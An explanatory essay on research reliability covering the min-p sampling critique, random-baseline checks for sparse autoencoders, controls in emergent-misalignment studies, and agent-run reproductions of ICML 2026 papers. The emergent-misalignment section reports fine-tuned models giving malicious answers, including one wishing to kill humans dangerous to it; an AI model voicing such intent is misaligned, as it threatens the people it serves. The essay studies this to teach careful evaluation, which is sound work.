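Here min-p is stricter than top-p when the model gives one token a high probability, and more permissive when the probability is spread over many tokens. This matters most at high temperatures, which even out the probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of "light" falls from 98.3% to 34.4% when the temperature rises from 1 to 3. At the higher temperature, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

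### What the paper claimed

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. They presented four kinds of evidence: mathematics and science benchmarks, a creative-writing test judged by another language model, human ratings, and figures on how many programmers had adopted min-p.

The min-p paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025 and earned an oral presentation. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 11,672 submissions and 213 orals. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) critiqued the paper in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) explains that the critique began with a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all samplers were roughly equal and that selective reporting could make any of them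 look best.

### The missing third of the ratings

In the human evaluation, people read three stories from each configuration and rated their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The version reviewers saw described two samplers, min-p and top-p. The data file the authors posted also contained ratings for basic sampling. These made up a third of the total, but the paper never mentioned them, so readers could discover the omission only by opening the file.

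The first author confirmed the omission, and the authors added the missing scores to the final version on 15 March 2025, after the review had ended. As far as Schaeffer could tell, they didn't notify the reviewers. They posted a public comment about some of their changes, but he considers it incomplete.

The file also contained the participants' written comments, which the authors had described as favouring min-p over top-p. The critics sorted the comments by hand and found that more participants preferred basic sampling than min-p, and only slightly more preferred min-p than top-p. In the current version of the paper, the authors say only that the feedback was varied.

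### One test for a claim about every setting

According to the reviewed version, min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings", and a t-test gave p < 0.05. A t-test checks whether a difference between averages is larger than chance would easily produce. A careful reader could have noticed that a single test did not match a claim about every setting. The authors later explained that they had pooled the data across both measures, all three temperatures, and the "low diversity" and "high diversity" settings of each sampler.

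The table below averages the paper's current scores over the three temperatures.

| Setting and measure | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity: quality | 7.35 | 5.71 | 7.47 |
| Low diversity: diversity | 7.26 | 2.16 | 6.78 |
| High diversity: quality | 7.55 | 7.51 | 7.86 |
| High diversity: diversity | 7.55 | 7.40 | 7.79 |

Min-p leads top-p by 1.78 points overall, but about 90% of that lead comes from the low-diversity setting, where top-p's total was 10% and min-p's *p*_base was 0.2. In the four-word example, a total of 10% leaves only "mat" even when the model's probabilities are spread out, whereas a *p*_base of 0.2 still allows all four words. Three stories written under that top-p limit are bound to be alike. The first author told the critics to focus on the high-diversity setting because the low-diversity one was "quite experimental".

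Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each of the other samplers in the high-diversity setting, on both measures and at each temperature. Five of these 12 tests were significant at the 5% level, and one remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Min-p failed their stricter test of whether it was better in all 12 comparisons.

The ratings are consistent with either no difference between the samplers or a small advantage for min-p, which has the highest average in all 12 comparisons. They can't establish an advantage, because everyone rated the same three stories from each configuration. More raters would have measured opinions of those stories more precisely, but wouldn't have shown whether the stories were typical of the sampler's output. Basic sampling gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It has no *p* to adjust, so its low-diversity and high-diversity scores should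 differ only by chance. They differ by 0.27 points on average, the same as min-p's average lead over basic sampling in the high-diversity setting.

The authors responded with a new human study that used different software, a different task and different rating instructions. They say it reinforced their findings, but the critics read the same data as further evidence that min-p is no better.

### More settings for the new method

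In the creative-writing test, the paper reported that min-p won 52.01% of comparisons against a fixed opponent and top-p won 50.07%. The first author later shared scores that included two results for each method. The paper had used the higher result for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) and the lower one for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). Min-p had also been tried with more settings than top-p. Readers of the reviewed paper could not see any of this because it came without the scores or the code for this test. The current version gives 50.43% for top-p, which reduces min-p's lead from 1.94 percentage points to 1.58.

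Only new experiments could show how much tuning mattered on the benchmarks. The critics ran 18 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with many settings of each sampler. For each sampler, they randomly sampled up to 100 settings, kept the best score, and repeated this 150 times to compare the samplers at equal amounts of tuning. The sampler made little difference for 15 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

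The authors replied that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied it from the authors' notebook, which the authors then clarified. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p now did better on two of Google's Gemma models.

Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing samplers at a fixed temperature, because users often choose the temperature first. This comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't test which sampler gives the best results overall.

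### 54,000 repositories

The reviewed version stated that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories (software projects) used min-p, with 1.1 million stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) between them. The critics added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. The authors had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also finds a lot of unrelated text, and they withdrew both figures.

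A reader couldn't have disproved the adoption figures from the paper alone, but they were surprising enough to justify a quick search. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, instead cited min-p's adoption as a strength. The area chair also praised min-p's advantage at low temperatures, although the paper claims one at high temperatures. Schaeffer (2026) complains that the scores and the oral presentation were left unchanged after the retraction because ICLR had no procedure for reopening the decision.

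The final version instead cited the popularity of software packages that include min-p. The critics compare this to publishing a book and taking credit for the whole library. The current version adds that a package's popularity reflects many factors, which is a fair correction. Min-p is available in several widely used packages, but that doesn't show how many people use it.

### What remains in dispute

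Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that min-p is better in quality and diversity, and they cite outside tests in support. The critics think all samplers perform about the same when tuned equally, though they want more research before calling that settled. They accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit from min-p at high temperatures.

That benefit is clear in the paper's GSM8K results for one model, Mistral 7B. When the temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.5, accuracy falls from 36.09% to 0.68% with top-p, but only from 35.18% to 18.42% with min-p. But anyone who wants correct answers would choose the lower temperature. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, min-p scores 24.55% at temperature 3 and top-p scores 0.46%. Guessing would score 25%, so min-p seems to have kept the output readable but not accurate. Writers might accept some loss of accuracy for more varied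 stories, but three stories per configuration are far too few to show whether they would get more variety.

### Checks that need only the paper

A reader can check an abstract against the tables by looking for words such as "consistently" and "across", then searching for a table entry that contradicts them. The caption above the min-p paper's main benchmark table is "Min-p sampling achieves superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". Min-p has the top score in eight of the ten columns. Top-p scores highest in one, and in the other every reported score is zero. Top-p also scores higher with a larger model at temperature 0.5, by 40.18% to 38.17%. These exceptions are small, and the text includes the caveat that the two methods perform similarly at low temperatures, so the caption overstates the result in a way that editing could fix.

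To check a claim against its statistical test, the reader has to know what data went into the test. The data must include a result for each setting if the claim is about all settings, and several samples of the method's output if the claim is about the method. If the paper pools its results, readers can usually tell from the table whether a few entries account for most of the difference.

Arithmetic can show whether a reported percentage is possible. A test score is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. On a 30-question test, 12 correct answers make 40.0% and 13 make 43.3%, so a single run can't score 41.0%. Three runs can't average 41.0% either, because 36 correct answers out of 90 make 40.0% and 37 make 41.1%. Ten runs can average 41.0%, with 123 correct answers out of 300. An impossible score may mean that the authors averaged more runs than they mention,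 gave partial credit, dropped some questions or made a typo. For percentages given to one decimal place, the check only works with fewer than 1,000 answers, because with 1,000 or more every percentage is possible.

Psychologists apply the same check to average ratings and call it the GRIM test. The min-p paper reports an average of 2.40 from 54 valid participants, but 54 whole-number ratings can't produce that average, because 129/54 rounds to 2.39 and 130/54 to 2.41. With 53 participants, 127/53 does round to 2.40. Of the table's 36 averages, 34 are possible with 53 participants, and the other two are off by 0.01. The critics' t-tests also imply 53 participants, and miscounting by one out of 54 is a harmless mistake.

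Some of the GPQA scores are similarly puzzling. The benchmark's main set has 448 questions, and 23 of the 26 scores in the table correspond to a whole number of correct answers. Min-p's score of 29.18% at temperature 0.7 doesn't, because 130 correct answers would give 29.02% and 131 would give 29.24%. Top-p scored 29.02%, so min-p's reported lead is smaller than one question. Whatever the explanation, a lead that small isn't evidence that either sampler is better.

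A slip is harmless if correcting it leaves every important comparison unchanged. The critique contains slips that don't affect its argument: the abstract has 49,000 repositories where the text has 54,000, and the critique refers to 12 models after listing 18. A possible error in the authors' new human study would matter more. One row gives min-p an average of 7.80, but the critics calculated 5.80 from the posted data. This may also be a typing error, but it would raise min-p's score by two points on a ten-point scale.

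### A conference track for refutations

The min-p critique is also the sample submission for a proposal by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who want machine-learning conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Journals can publish corrections and force retractions, but the big conferences mostly leave corrections and retractions to the authors. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews their work and a large following can count for more than evidence. For example, Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, but readers have to piece together from scattered online comments that one of its two authors has publicly called the other's results irreproducible.

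Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about something important. The conference would link it to the original paper, whose authors could respond during the review. NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks for similar reasons. In 2025 the conference had a main track, a datasets and benchmarks track and a position paper track, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It had no track for refutations.

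One objection to a special track for critiques is that the main tracks already accept important ones, and one even won an award. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticized work or have ties to it. Another objection is that the track would attract nitpicking and feuds, which they hope strict criteria would prevent.

The most serious objection is that refutations can be wrong too. The proposal cites researchers who critiqued a defence against manipulated images, then had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. The min-p critics also had to repeat their benchmark runs after the original authors privately questioned the prompt format, and the results changed for two models. Without that exchange, the first version of the critique would have been slightly wrong, which is a good reason to give the original authors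 a formal part in the review.

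## Controls in alignment research: sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment

The basic-sampling ratings missing from the min-p paper were in effect a control. Controls matter even more in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers often invent a measure for something nobody has measured before, so readers have no outside score to compare the results with.

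Controls can greatly affect how much readers should trust a result, as two papers from early 2025 show. In a paper on sparse autoencoders, a random control undercut a popular way of showing that researchers had found a model's concepts. In a paper on emergent misalignment, several controls supported a result that experts had failed to predict.

### Features that people can label

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because many unrelated topics affect it. A common hypothesis is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across the whole list.

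A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to find these directions. It approximates each list **x** as a weighted sum,

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where each **d** is a direction and each *z* is its strength at that point in the text. An SAE for Gemma might have 73,728 directions, but its training keeps all but about 160 of the strengths at zero for any one word. The part that computes the strengths is the encoder, and the part that stores the directions is the decoder. Each direction, together with the text that activates it, is called a feature. Early SAEs had features for DNA sequences and legal terms.

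Nobody can label 73,728 features by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to guess which other passages activate the feature. Many researchers took high scores on this test as evidence that an SAE had found concepts the network had learned.

### Similar scores from networks that had learned nothing

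Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the automated interpretability score depends on the language model having been trained. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model, the trained and random versions' scores overlapped. The random copies scored relatively poorly only among the smaller models.

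A copy of the model with random weights can't predict text and contains no learned concepts. If the features a sparse autoencoder finds in that copy score as well as those it finds in the trained model, a high score is almost no evidence of learned concepts, even if the individual feature labels look impressive.

The random copies probably get their readable features from the text itself. A given word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers always scramble that list in the same way. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to one word, and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues also tested the trained model with each word's numbers replaced by fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell nearly to chance.

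In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random copies stayed close to single words. So training changes what an SAE finds, but the score doesn't reflect the change. Heap and colleagues state that they aren't claiming SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title fits the evidence better because it is about the metrics. They also cite two earlier tests in which trained models clearly did better than random ones, one on a single-layer language model and one on models of chess.

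### The saliency maps of 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of testing an explanation method on a random network. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights, starting with the last layers and working back towards the input. They also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains the classifier should change a lot in both cases.

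Some maps hardly changed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. Some methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero even when the network had been trained on random labels and could do no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to edge detection, which outlines objects without a trained model. The outlines looked convincing because people expected a classifier to rely on the object.

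The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right. A map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### How strong are the random baselines?

Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that the SAEs described the random networks correctly, since those networks do carry information about which word they received. If so, the SAEs were not in error, but a good label still does not show that the network learned the concept.

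Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They froze the decoder's directions at random values, froze the encoder, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points (a "soft-frozen" decoder). They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

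These close matches come from the soft-frozen version. In reconstructing the model's activity, one fully trained SAE scored 0.85 and its soft-frozen version 0.79, but the frozen-decoder version scored only 0.58 and the frozen-encoder version 0.60. In causal editing, a trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the frozen versions about 0.6. But the frozen-decoder version and the trained SAE both scored 0.70 on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment.

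The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It can satisfy this rule and still reach a similarity of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

with a useful direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in a list of 2,304 numbers typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. Training therefore had plenty of room to move the directions towards something real, and the good scores of this baseline are weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

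A separate test on artificial data is more worrying for SAEs, because the right answer was known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features, some common and some rare, into lists of 100 numbers. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the lists, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

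The best defence so far is to show that a feature controls what a model does. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activity before and after training that made it give malicious answers. From 2.1 million SAE features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding its direction to the model's activity. Adding one feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the retrained models.

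A label score can't provide this kind of evidence. Choosing the best of 1,000 features leaves some room for luck, but luck doesn't easily explain why the same feature worked in several altered models. To find out how much the SAE contributed, researchers could repeat the search with a frozen decoder and see whether the best feature from that search steers the model as well as the original one did.

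### Insecure code and malicious answers

The malicious answers in that experiment are an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when the researchers asked the model for its wish, it answered that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it.

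Such a result could have several mundane explanations, and the study included a comparison to test each of the obvious ones. The rates and findings below come from Quanta Magazine and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Explanation it tests | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a wider set |
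| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | The questions provoke such answers | Almost none |
| Fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests | Any fine-tuning on code does this | No broad misalignment |
| Fine-tuned on the same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | Insecure code is harmful to learn from, whatever the reason for it | No broad misalignment |
| Jailbroken, meaning fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests | The model has merely stopped refusing | Far fewer than with insecure code |

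The teaching comparison is the most informative, because the model learned to write the same code in response to a different request. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) confirms that these models go on to write insecure code about as often as the others, which rules out a failure to learn the task that would have made the control worthless. Betley's team suggested that an assistant seems malicious when it slips flaws into code without being asked, but not when it supplies them for a class.

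### What a reader could have seen on the first day

The result was surprising. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict it. Surprise is a reason to start from low prior odds, but strong controls can overcome them. Suppose a reader gave the claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If a real effect would almost always produce this pattern of results and an artefact would produce it one time in 50, the likelihood ratio is about 50. The odds become 50/19 ≈ 2.6, a probability of about 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show why dismissing the paper for being strange would have been a mistake.

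Readers had less reason to trust the size of the effect than its existence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 48 questions they had fixed in advance gave about 6%, which is the better estimate. The effect was also weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the researchers asked for code. A careful reader could have concluded that the effect was probably real in GPT-4o, but that nobody yet knew how general it was.

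### Replications in other models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with insecure code, using a stricter definition of misalignment, and also found it after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They trained three models on each dataset. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of requests didn't produce the effect. Quanta reports that researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers up to 40% of the time from models trained on bad medical or financial advice.

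Results from open models were more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, each time with two different random seeds. Another model then scored their completions of 240 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted an effect as consistent if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse with both seeds.

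| Model | Gap with the first seed | Gap with the second seed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.06 | 4.42 | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | Partial |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | Partial |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | Partial |
| Seven others, up to 120 billion | | | No effect |

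Their headline is that only 2 of the 12 showed the effect consistently, but this count makes the results look more divided than they are. Llama's gap of 0.99 failed the significance test and Qwen's 1.02 passed it, though the two are practically equal. All ten gaps in the table point the same way, so "5 of 12 in at least one run" is just as fair a summary. (The text says that six models never showed the effect, but the table lists seven, and only seven brings the total to 12.)

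Schreiber and Goldstein also suggest that a model needs more than about 200 billion parameters to show the effect consistently. Some results from smaller models don't fit that threshold. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) names Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as one of the two models that Betley's team found most affected. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, including the much newer Qwen3.5-27B, and found clearly harmful answers to ordinary chatbot requests. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which well under 1% of open models' answers were misaligned. The studies used different questions, judges and training settings, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

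The scoring method alone can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons within a study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies, if the same judge scores both the treated models and the controls.

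### Why the cause is still in dispute

A replication can confirm that an effect exists without confirming the explanation for it. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to overtraining. They saved each model at several points during training and looked for the last saved version without a significant gap. By that point, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping early is a useful precaution, but a gap too small to be significant could already have been there.

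*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that the model has lost its inhibitions rather than become malicious. The jailbroken comparison counts against this, and so does an OpenAI experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and so had few inhibitions to lose. That model gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, 7% in all, but became broadly misaligned only after training on incorrect answers.

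Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They measured how close each question was to the training examples in the original model's internal activity. After training, closer questions got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This correlation somewhat overstates the support for their theory, because they correlated averages of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best. Their experiment on format is more convincing. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They conclude that harmful content can't fully explain the effect.

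Surface features can also mislead in the other direction. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. The apparent cure came largely from a difference in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Does the control test the rival explanation?

A reader can work out what result a rival explanation predicts for a control. If it predicts the same result as the paper's claim, the control can't decide between them. For example, the test by Heap and colleagues with noise in place of words would not have been enough on its own. Scores near chance would fit the claim that the label test can distinguish meaning from nonsense, but noise should also lower the scores if the readable features come from the text and not from learning. Only the random copies,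 which received real text, could separate the two explanations.

The secure-code control in the emergent misalignment study has the same limitation. It rules out the possibility that any training on code makes a model malicious, but not that any sufficiently odd data does, since secure code isn't odd. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested odd but harmless data on Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% of the time after training on scatological but harmless answers. These rates can't be compared directly with the 5.9% for GPT-4o, because the models and the scoring differed. But the experiment does show that training data needn't be harmful to cause misalignment, which the secure-code control couldn't test.

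The control also has to be measured where the effect would appear. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley, retrained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data with seven random seeds. Misalignment on the usual questions was near zero, as before, but it rose to 7.1% when the questions were worded like the teaching requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on the reworded questions, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3%. They found that the teaching context had partly hidden the problem in GPT-4.1. The original contrast on ordinary questions still holds, but it no longer shows that a good reason for the code makes the training safe. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* treats misalignment in such a control as a matter of degree rather than a fixed minimum.

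A near-zero rate of misaligned answers is stronger evidence when it is based on more answers. If a model gives no misaligned answers to eight questions asked 100 times each, the upper 95% limit on its true rate for those questions is about 3/800, or 0.4%. With ten answers to each question, the limit would be nearly 4%, so the model could still have much of the 6% effect. The seven seeds also matter because the result of any single training run could be a fluke.

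Newer studies include many of these comparisons from the start. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and paired 12 of the datasets with controls that had the same requests but good answers. They tested the models on 3,202 items, left out items on the subject of the training data, and measured loss of ability separately from bad behaviour. The effect stayed near zero in the controls, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning on those requests can account for it. But they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any difference between two particular models.

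## Mass retests in 2026: ICML papers and fifty findings about language models

Retests of single papers don't show what share of a field's results hold up. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had become cheap enough for people to try to measure that share for a whole conference. Two projects retested papers from ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. A third, by Queen and Zou, retested 50 findings about language models to see whether they still applied. Most of the rates from these projects measure something else in addition to how often results hold up.

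### A 19-day challenge

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site where people discuss preprints, ran a contest to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML. Anyone could pick a paper, set a coding agent to work on it and publish a logbook of the results. In the organizers' August report, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid counts 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks, covering 2,226 papers.

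| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

The rows overlap, since a paper can have one verified claim and one falsified claim. Many other attempts were inconclusive, often because files were missing or the agent tested the claim only on a small scale.

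The 51% is the share of papers with at least one verified claim, so it shouldn't be read as the share of claims that held up. If every paper had five claims, the 12% of papers with full marks would contribute all five, and another 39% would contribute between one and four. The share of verified claims would then be between 20% and 43%. This range isn't a base rate for true claims, because a claim that nobody managed to verify may still be true.

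### How a claim earned its verdict

In its instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face asked for one page per major claim, with the exact commands, the output and the running time. If the authors had released no code, the agent had to write its own. The contest therefore mixed reruns with independent reproductions, and the totals don't separate them.

A language model then read each logbook and gave a verdict on each claim. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for a full reproduction, two for a full falsification, one for a small-scale ("toy") reproduction and nothing for anything else. Giving both full results the same score was sensible because it removed the incentive to agree with the paper. But an agent that concluded it couldn't settle a claim earned nothing, so participants had a reason to report a definite result even in doubtful cases.

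Agents were allowed to run a toy test only when the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible, and they had to label it as a toy test. Some of these tests had very little to do with the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, chose a paper about a more efficient way of splitting a language model's work between a local device and the cloud. According to the logbook, a small Claude model was given ten mathematics problems, twice each, and got 70% right. This measured the accuracy of a different model and did not test the method's efficiency. JIghomena expected the judge to give it four points, one per claim.

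Swapping the model didn't count as a toy test. If a paper used a commercial model that was too expensive to query, an agent could use a similar open model, explain the choice and still earn full marks, provided the model wasn't the paper's contribution. In the terms used here, such a test is a replication. A successful replication is better evidence than a successful rerun, because the claim has held for a new model. But a failure is harder to interpret, since the published numbers may be correct for the original model.

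### The leaders' results

Someone replying to ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the leaderboard from the contest's public files and included a breakdown for the top two.

| Participant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 |

Ai-sherpa verified 91% of the claims its logbooks covered, and ProCreations verified 83%. Across the contest, about half of the papers had no verified claims. The leaders may have had better agents, chosen easier papers or learned what the judge would accept. Participants picked their own papers, so the results can't separate these explanations, but the wide gap suggests that the overall rates depend heavily on who attempted the retests.

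One participant, ai-sherpa, may account for most of the 266 fully reproduced papers. Only one logbook per paper counted for each participant, so ai-sherpa's 363 logbooks covered 363 different papers. They contained 171 claims without a "verified" verdict, which belong to at most 171 papers, so at least 363 − 171 = 192 papers had all their claims verified by ai-sherpa alone. The organizers may have left some of these out of their total, for example because another team disagreed. Ai-sherpa averaged 19 papers a day, so nobody can have read many of those logbooks closely.

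### Verified and falsified at once

In the recount, 405 claims from 240 papers had been verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The number of papers is close to the organizers' count of 242. The same model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook, so differences between judges can't explain the conflicts.

One paper stated a mathematical result for a range that included the endpoint α = 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested that endpoint at 60 widths and found that the result failed there. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that the result held. It also saw a miss at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because the evidence in each supported its conclusion.

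These two experiments don't deserve equal weight. A claim about a whole range is false if it fails at one point, however many other points agree. If ProCreations' calculation is right, the paper's claim is wrong as stated, though the authors might be able to fix it just by leaving out the endpoint. Readers who saw only the two verdicts would have thought the evidence was evenly balanced.

Such conflicts were common among the falsifications that the recount examined. ProCreations recorded 267 falsifications, and for 142 of them another participant had marked the identically worded claim as verified. Many of the other 125 claims may have had no second attempt. The 242 papers with conflicts are about 11% of all 2,226 papers, but only papers that more than one team tried could show a conflict, so the rate of disagreement among those was higher.

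### What happened to the falsifications

Reviewers did go back to some of the falsifications. Abid describes several confirmed faults:

- a flawed theorem about robustness
- counterexamples that appeared only late in a run, after shorter experiments had stopped
- a loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimize) that differed between the theory and the code
- scores distorted by padding, the filler that brings inputs to the same length

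Some other falsifications turned out to be wrong themselves. The organizers also contacted authors, who confirmed several of the findings and began making corrections.

An author's confirmation is much stronger evidence than the judge's verdict, because the author knows the experiment and has little reason to concede a fault that isn't there. The late counterexamples show that verifications can be wrong too. An agent that stops an experiment too early can easily "verify" a claim that fails later.

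The organizers promised to check the winners' logbooks by hand before awarding prizes, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Only participants competing for the $500 award for best falsification had to publish the full record of what their agent had done. The verdicts were frozen at the deadline, so the contest's website may still show a falsification that later review has overturned. A verdict is a reason to open the logbook and see what the agent tested, and readers who don't have time for that should give the verdict little weight.

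### The 168 oral papers

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used agents to review all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. The agents downloaded the code, models and data where they could, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper. SAI published the results on 22 July.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that SAI completed 105 reproductions. In 34 of these papers, more than 40% of the claims reproduced, and in eight, more than 80% did. 程 (Cheng Qian, 2026) gives the same two counts in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

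The two versions are unlikely to both be right. If the 92 papers are among the 105, both versions can hold only if the other 13 papers all scored 40% or lower. Jiqizhixin also reports that the scores hardly change when SAI includes papers with fewer claims, so those 13 should resemble the rest. If they do, the chance that all 13 scored 40% or lower is (58/92)¹³, or about 1 in 400. The 34 and eight probably belong to the 92, since Cheng gives the rule that produced that number, but the two accounts don't settle it. The result is similar either way, at 8.7% of 92 papers or 7.6% of 105. Dividing by 168 would be a mistake, because it would count as failures the papers that SAI never managed to run.

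### Why so few passed

A paper with exactly five claims passes the 80% line only if all five are reproduced, because the share has to be above 80% and four out of five is exactly 80%. Cheng opens the article by calling the 58 papers at or below the 40% line impossible to reproduce. That is too harsh, because a paper could have two of its five claims confirmed and still be in that group.

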